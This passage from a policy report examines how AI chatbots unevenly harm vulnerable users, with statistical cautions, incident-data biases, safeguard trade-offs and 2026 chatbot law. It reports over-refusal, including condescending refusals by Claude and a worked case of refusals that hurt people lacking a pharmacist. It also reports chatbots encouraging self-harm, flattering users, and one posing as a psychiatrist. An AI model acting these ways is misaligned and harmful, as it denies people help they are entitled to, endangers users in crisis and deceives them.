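Comparing a chatbot's effects on two groups is harder still. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that the difference between the effects in two halves of a sample has twice the margin of error of the average effect. If the difference is also half the size of the average effect, detecting it takes 4², or 16, times as many people as detecting the average effect. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting this difference. If the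 trial did detect it, the estimate would on average be more than three times too large.

A trial that finds no difference between groups is therefore weak evidence that they fared equally. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), psychologically vulnerable participants did not report significantly greater social effects from a chatbot than other participants did. To show that two groups fared alike, a study must rule out any difference large enough to matter. The pain-management audit did this for 24 versions of AI models on 50 cases. It found that the models' severity ratings for patients of different races and sexes were equivalent to within one point.

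Another way to check a finding of no difference is to plant a known gap in the data and see whether the analysis detects it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) used this check. Its analysis measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not distinguish a planted gap of 0.10 from zero, so it might also miss a real gap of that size.

Testing many groups creates the opposite problem, false alarms. Two sexes, four racial groups and five age bands make 40 combinations. If a chatbot treated them all alike and a researcher tested each at the usual 5% threshold, on average two would look significant by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87%.

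Researchers can correct for this by using stricter thresholds. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two methods. Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarms, while the Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of findings that are false alarms. Stricter thresholds also make real gaps harder to detect, especially in small groups. A reasonable compromise is to search for possible gaps with the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method, then test those gaps again on new data.

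### When does a gap in answers become a gap in harm?

The voting audit found that Spanish speakers would get worse answers, but it did not show that they lost more votes as a result. The gap in harm could be smaller or larger than the gap in answer quality, depending on how many people in each group act on a faulty answer without checking it.

A minimum standard for claiming a gap in harm would require four things:

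- evidence from real users in both groups, not only invented ones;
- a measured loss, such as a rejected ballot or delayed treatment, and evidence that users had acted on the chatbot's answer;
- a comparison with similar people who did not get the faulty answer;
- a difference between the groups that is larger than its margin of error, after allowing for linked observations and the number of groups tested.

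For the Arizona signature deadline, researchers could survey voters whose mail ballots had mismatched signatures, asking where and in which language they looked up the deadline and what date they were given. They could then compare how often voters given the right date and those given a wrong one lost their votes, separately for English and Spanish speakers.

Studies like this need many people because serious harm is rare. Researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 2%, and about 23,500 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%. Developers can fix worse answers in Spanish without waiting for such a study, because the gap is already a fault in the product.

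### Who gets into the incident records?

Incident databases collect reports of harm linked to AI, mainly from news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, held 9,218. An incident enters a database only if someone notices the harm, recognises AI as a cause and records it, and the database then picks up a report of it. A sudden, shocking harm to an English-speaking person with resources is much more likely to be included than a slow harm to marginalised people.

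A small number of people also choose most of the submissions. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that almost all of the database's media reports are in English. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, every account came from a third party, such as a journalist or regulator, rather than from a child. Slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot were probably undercounted because they rarely produce a single event to report.

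The commonest error is to read a rising number of incidents as a sign that each use has become more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues show why with estimates of American users' conversations about suicide or self-harm:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
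| Share of conversations with such a response | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, total harm rose while the risk per conversation fell. The totals are probably too high, because they rely on OpenAI's results for especially difficult test conversations. Mengesha and colleagues also applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot and to users of all ages, so the estimates can't show whether the risk fell for teenagers.

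Complaints have a similar bias. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, examined nine fraud and consumer-protection cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission had both the complaints and the companies' lists of affected customers. Among otherwise similar areas, the number of complaints per victim fell by 61% as the Black share of the population rose from zero to 100%, and by 43% as the Hispanic share did.

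Raval suggests that lower social trust explains the pattern. Not knowing how to complain is an unlikely explanation, because the pattern also held among victims who had lost thousands of dollars and had a strong reason to find out. He calculated that complaints from majority-Black areas should count about twice as much as those from a typical area. After weighting, the implied rate of victimisation in heavily Black areas was more than three times that in areas with few Black residents, although the unweighted number of complaints per person was only slightly higher.

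Raval studied fraud and compared areas rather than individuals, so his weights can't be applied directly to chatbot complaints. But a developer that keeps conversation logs has something like his customer lists. It could find the users who received a known error, such as the outdated Arizona deadline, and check which of them reported it. If it also knew users' approximate locations, it could estimate which communities were underrepresented in its complaints.

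## What protects vulnerable users, and what does the protection cost?

A developer that finds its chatbot failing some users can improve the answers or add safeguards. The usual safeguards are warnings, links to official sources, refusals, hand-offs to a human, alerts to parents, age checks, limits on data use and tests with affected groups before release. Most of them take something from users, such as time, privacy or an answer they needed.

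There is little evidence that protections for vulnerable users prevent harm. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, finds that commercial chatbots lack effective safeguards and independent safety testing. It also calls the available policy solutions untested.

### Warnings and official links

Warnings are the easiest safeguard to add. Some tell users that answers may be wrong, and others remind them that they are talking to a machine. SB 243, a California law from 2025, requires companion chatbots to remind minors every three hours to take a break. Two bills introduced in Virginia in 2026 would have required chatbots to disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human.

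Such a reminder can help a child who is confused about what a chatbot is. Sophie Rottenberg would have learned nothing new from it, because she had set up her AI therapist herself.

Warnings about errors leave users to work out which answers are wrong, and may protect the company more than the user. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the EU AI Act, Europe's main law on AI, a chatbot's invented information does not count as banned deception if the provider has warned users that this can happen, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

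A link to an official source is more useful because it shows people where to check. Its usefulness depends on whether a public body keeps the page current and whether the user can read it, which many Spanish-speaking voters could not count on. The election audits counted links but did not measure whether anyone followed them.

### Refusing risky topics

Developers can train a model to decline certain subjects or add a filter that blocks them. Both methods prevent some dangerous answers, but they also lead chatbots to refuse questions they should answer, which most harms people with no other source of help.

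In this invented example, a chatbot answers a question about medicines correctly 90% of the time, and its developer is considering making the chatbot refuse to answer. Of every 1,000 people who ask, 900 could ask a pharmacist instead, who would be right 95% of the time. The other 100 would have to guess, and would be right 60% of the time.

| | Right answers if the chatbot replies | Right answers if it refuses |
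|---|---|---|
| 900 people with a pharmacist | 810 | 855 |
| 100 people without one | 90 | 60 |
| Total | 900 | 915 |

A developer that looked only at the total would have the chatbot refuse to answer the question, and people without a pharmacist would bear the whole loss. The developer could avoid this by having the chatbot answer and urge users who can to check with a pharmacist.

The calculation treats every wrong answer as equally bad. If a wrong answer could kill someone and no answer would only cause delay, refusing might be better even for people without a pharmacist. Instructions for self-harm are an easier case because they offer the user no comparable benefit. Questions about drugs, abuse or sex are harder because the same words may come from someone in danger or someone trying to avoid it.

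### Crisis detection, human help and parental alerts

Crisis detection relies on software that scans conversations for signs of danger. The product can then show a helpline number, alert a relative or pass the conversation to a human. JCOTS cites a 2025 study in which researchers simulated teenagers' health crises, including suicidal thoughts and sexual assault, on 25 chatbots:

| | General-purpose chatbots | Companion chatbots |
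|---|---|---|
| Responded appropriately | Over 80% | 22.2% |
| Recognised the need for clinical help | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the user to a specific service | 73.3% | 11.1% |

The gap suggests that companion products could improve a great deal with existing techniques. However, the study does not show how many real teenagers would contact the service. ChatGPT repeatedly gave Rottenberg sensible referrals, but she never told her therapist that she was suicidal.

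Stronger interventions need more accurate detection. An unnecessary helpline number is a small nuisance, but an unnecessary call to the police could bring officers to the home of an undocumented migrant or frighten someone with paranoid delusions. One of the Virginia bills would have required companies to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours when a user showed signs of a mental health crisis. ChatGPT has so many users that even a very accurate detector would raise many false alarms.

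California's SB 1119 requires a chatbot's operator to alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and the operator could be liable for failing to act (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September.

Raine's parents found his conversations only after his death, so the case for alerting parents is strong. However, an alert could endanger a teenager who is confiding about a violent parent, or one whose parents would throw him out for being gay. Teenagers who expect an alert may also stop confiding or lie about their age. Leaving the details of the conversation out of the alert and letting teenagers name another trusted adult could reduce these risks. Alerts can also fail, as those in ChatGPT for Teens did when outsiders tested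 them.

All of these protections require software to analyse intimate conversations, and each alert creates more sensitive data. In the original plan for the Character.AI sale, the chats of flagged users came with a risk score.

### Age checks

Companies can check age in three main ways: asking users for a birth date, estimating age from behaviour or appearance, or requiring proof such as a driving licence. A birth date is easy to fake, while a licence is harder to fake but ties a legal identity to the account.

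OpenAI estimates age from how people use ChatGPT and gives those it judges to be under 18 a restricted version. JCOTS warns that users can get around many age checks, but it does not give error rates. To illustrate the effect of these rates with invented figures, suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, 1 million of them under 18, and its system recognises 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It would restrict 900,000 minors and 450,000 adults, and miss 100,000 minors.

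Those adults would have to accept the restricted version or prove their age. Proving it is hardest for people without current identity documents, and riskiest for people with a reason to hide who they are, such as abuse survivors or undocumented migrants.

Adam's Law is meant to limit the data involved. It relies on another California law under which a device's operating system or app store sends an app the user's age bracket. The office of Senator Padilla, the bill's author, calls this signal "privacy protective", and it does reveal less to an app than a scanned licence would. But the signal depends on the age someone entered when setting up the device, so it may be wrong on a shared family tablet or a phone a child set up alone.

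Privacy advocates can reasonably object that age checks burden all users to protect a minority. The best reply is that companies cannot give children special protection without checking age. The disagreement narrows if a company makes the standard version of its chatbot safe enough for a 15-year-old, because it then needs age checks only for the features it reserves for adults.

### Data limits and tests with affected groups

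Data that a company never keeps cannot leak or be sold. One of the Virginia bills would have banned training on minors' messages without a parent's written consent. JCOTS goes further and recommends that minors' accounts also keep no data between chats by default.

A strict ban on retaining conversations protects privacy more reliably than a promise of good security, but it can weaken crisis detection. A chatbot with no record of earlier conversations can't detect that a user has become more desperate over three weeks. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to carry this information between conversations, and the ban would prevent them. A narrow exception might allow a short summary that expires after a few weeks and that the company may use only for crisis detection.

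Privacy settings also place a burden on users, who may not get accurate information about them. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* asked two OpenAI models about training on users' conversations. GPT-4o answered that OpenAI did this only if users opted in, while GPT-5 answered that it might do so unless they opted out. A default of not training on conversations protects users even if they don't know which answer is correct.

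Testing with affected groups can reveal faults a developer would not think to look for, as P&P Care's pilot in mountainous areas did. Such tests cost money and delay a release, and participants have to give up time and sometimes sensitive information. A mandatory risk assessment is a weaker substitute if the company can do it without talking to anyone from the group at risk.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments to the AI Act extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This may make it easier for researchers to measure uneven impact on vulnerable users.

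### When does protection become paternalism?

Protecting vulnerable users can be paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with their choices for their own good. To treat these users differently, companies must first monitor everyone to find them. But an adult who tells a chatbot that life feels pointless may want to be heard without a stranger reading the conversation. Someone with a diagnosis may also get a more limited product than other adults, or condescending refusals like those Claude gave to users who seemed uneducated.

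The strongest reply is that people in a crisis may later welcome protection they would not have asked for at the time. Suicidal intent often passes, and many people are later glad someone intervened. Philosophers distinguish "soft" paternalism, which interferes only when a person's choice is not fully informed or voluntary, from "hard" paternalism, which overrides even a considered choice. Interrupting a month-long delusion is easier to defend as soft paternalism than forbidding a lonely but clear-headed adult to have an AI companion.

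Companies can respect both arguments by asking people, while they are well, whether they want to choose a trusted contact. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature does this, but it protects only those who set it up. Asking every new user to choose a contact or decline would reach more people without singling anyone out as vulnerable.

Galli and Novelli, like Fineman, treat vulnerability as universal, but argue that its degree depends on how an AI system is designed and used. A company could therefore reduce its chatbot's flattery for all users without diagnosing or surveilling anyone, though some users will miss the warmth.

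### The law in December 2026

The table shows how the main rules relate to the two framings.

| Rule | Status | Closest framing |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | In effect since February 2025 | Public risk, because it protects everyone |
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | In effect since February 2025 | Social justice, because it protects groups at a disadvantage |
| EU transparency duties | Generally in effect since August 2026 | Public risk |
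| EU duties for high-risk uses | From December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Both, because they cover safety and fundamental rights |
| California's SB 243 | In effect since January 2026 | Public risk, with extra rules for minors |
| California's Adam's Law | Signed in September 2026 | Both, because it aims to prevent severe harm to one group |
| US consumer-protection law | In effect | Mainly public risk |

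The EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities comes closest to addressing uneven impact, but it is narrow. It applies only if a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, materially distorts the person's behaviour, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The company need not have intended this. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that takes advantage of people with cognitive disabilities to sell them expensive medical products.

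A chatbot that gives Spanish speakers worse voting information would probably not break this rule, because a poor translation doesn't exploit anyone. The rule doesn't list grief or loneliness, although Galli and Novelli suggest reading "specific social situation" broadly enough to include vulnerability that arises from the interaction itself. The separate ban on manipulation may fill some of the gap. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives chatbots that promote self-harm as an example of banned manipulation.

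Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Future of Privacy Forum describes enforcement as highly fragmented. Many other duties have yet to take effect. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act* lists scoring exams as a high-risk use, so the rules should cover a chatbot that marks exams, but probably not one that only helps with homework.

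California's laws came out of a dispute over whether to protect minors by keeping them away from chatbots. SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users and bars sexually explicit material for known minors. CalMatters (2025) reported that a technology industry group came to support the bill after lawmakers changed it, while two child-safety groups withdrew their support. Those two groups backed AB 1064, which would have barred minors from many companion chatbots.

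Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025. In his veto message, reproduced by the California Legislature, he wrote that "we cannot prepare our youth for a future where AI is ubiquitous" by keeping them from using it. Newsday reported that industry critics had argued the bill could remove AI tutors and programs that detect early signs of dyslexia. If they were right, the bill would have hurt some of the children who most need help.

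Adam's Law, a compromise that OpenAI supported, limits how long minors can use companion chatbots and requires a risk assessment before a company releases a new or substantially changed one. An earlier version of the bill, summarised by CalMatters, set 1 July 2027 as the start date for the new duties, so nobody can yet judge the results.

American states had enacted sixteen chatbot bills by the end of July 2026. Most state proposals contain similar rules on disclosure, crisis protocols and chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. JCOTS points to long lists of exemptions, undefined terms such as "reasonable efforts", and attorneys general with too few staff to enforce the rules. Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August, though the House had approved a children's online safety bill that would require crisis resources and break reminders.

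The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already use its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. This test resembles the public-risk framing, but one could still argue under it that children or people in crisis cannot reasonably avoid an injury that others could.

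In September 2025 the FTC ordered companies including OpenAI, Alphabet and Character Technologies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected children. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. These demands for evidence are not findings that either company broke the law.

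States have similar powers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company's promotion of ChatGPT led consumers to believe the chatbot had clinical expertise. Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies over a chatbot called Emilie that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry".

Data-protection regulators can act too. In 2025 Italy's authority fined Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, €5 million, partly because the app had no adequate way to keep children out. Privacy law can therefore push a company to check users' ages, even though it also limits the data the company may collect to do so.

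### How Virginia's commission chose

The Virginia commission had two bills to consider. The House bill covered only companion chatbots and would have banned minors from using those capable of certain harms, such as encouraging violence or having erotic conversations. The Senate bill defined chatbots broadly but had no special rules for minors.

JCOTS preferred the broader definition. In a British survey it cites, the AI "companion" that teenagers preferred was ChatGPT, so a law limited to products marketed as companions would miss most of this use. It also avoided recommending a complete ban for minors, noting that nearly 40% of teenage companion users in another survey said they had applied social skills practised with AI in real life. It organised its recommendations around six principles:

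| Principle | Examples of the options | A cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigate extreme harms for all users | Crisis protocols and an easy way to report harmful conversations | Software must analyse private chats |
| Target design features | A less flattering, non-romantic default and a break reminder every two hours | Adults need an account to use romantic features |
| Mandate transparency and accountability | Risk assessments and incident reports sent to state health agencies | Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee them |
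| Enable user choice | Restrictive defaults that users can change | Someone in crisis can change them too |
| Learn from the law | A review of the reported data after one year | Harm from a badly designed rule may continue until then |
| Engage affected communities | Consultation with young people on the draft law | No specific plan to consult disabled people or those with limited English |

The second principle avoids some of the conflict over age checks because everyone who uses a chatbot without an account, including children, would get the restricted version. The commission does not choose a method for checking the ages of people who create an account, so a determined teenager could still claim to be an adult.

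The first three principles mainly follow the public-risk framing. The sixth comes closest to the social-justice framing because it gives affected people a say, but its options mention only young people. The commission does not propose that companies report incidents separately by language, disability or income, so total incidents could fall while incidents in one group rise unnoticed.

The commission argues that legislators should act before the evidence is complete, because companies' voluntary promises did little to reduce the harms of social media while researchers were still debating its effects. Its case is strongest for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as incident reports and safer defaults. A mandatory call to the police needs more evidence first, because a mistake could cause serious harm.

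### Who can act at least cost?

Lawyers who study accidents often ask who could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. For chatbots, this is rarely the user. If 10 million people each spent five minutes checking the same answer, they would spend more than 800,000 hours in total, while 20 full-time testers work about 36,000 hours in a year.

The developer is usually best placed to reduce flattery, improve answers in Spanish and set protective defaults, because one change can reach many products. But it can't know every local rule. The deployer can restrict a chatbot to subjects it has tested, supply it with current documents and give users a person to call. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* gives deployers a reason to take these steps, since the airline had to pay for its chatbot's mistake.

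Public bodies can publish clear rules in the languages people use, and fund helplines and legal aid for those with nobody else to ask. They can also set minimum standards for every company. Taxpayers pay part of the cost, which is fair for a voting website that everyone needs but harder to justify for fixing a private company's product.

Users should make the decisions that depend on knowledge only they have. For example, a teenager usually knows better than OpenAI whether it is safe to alert his father.
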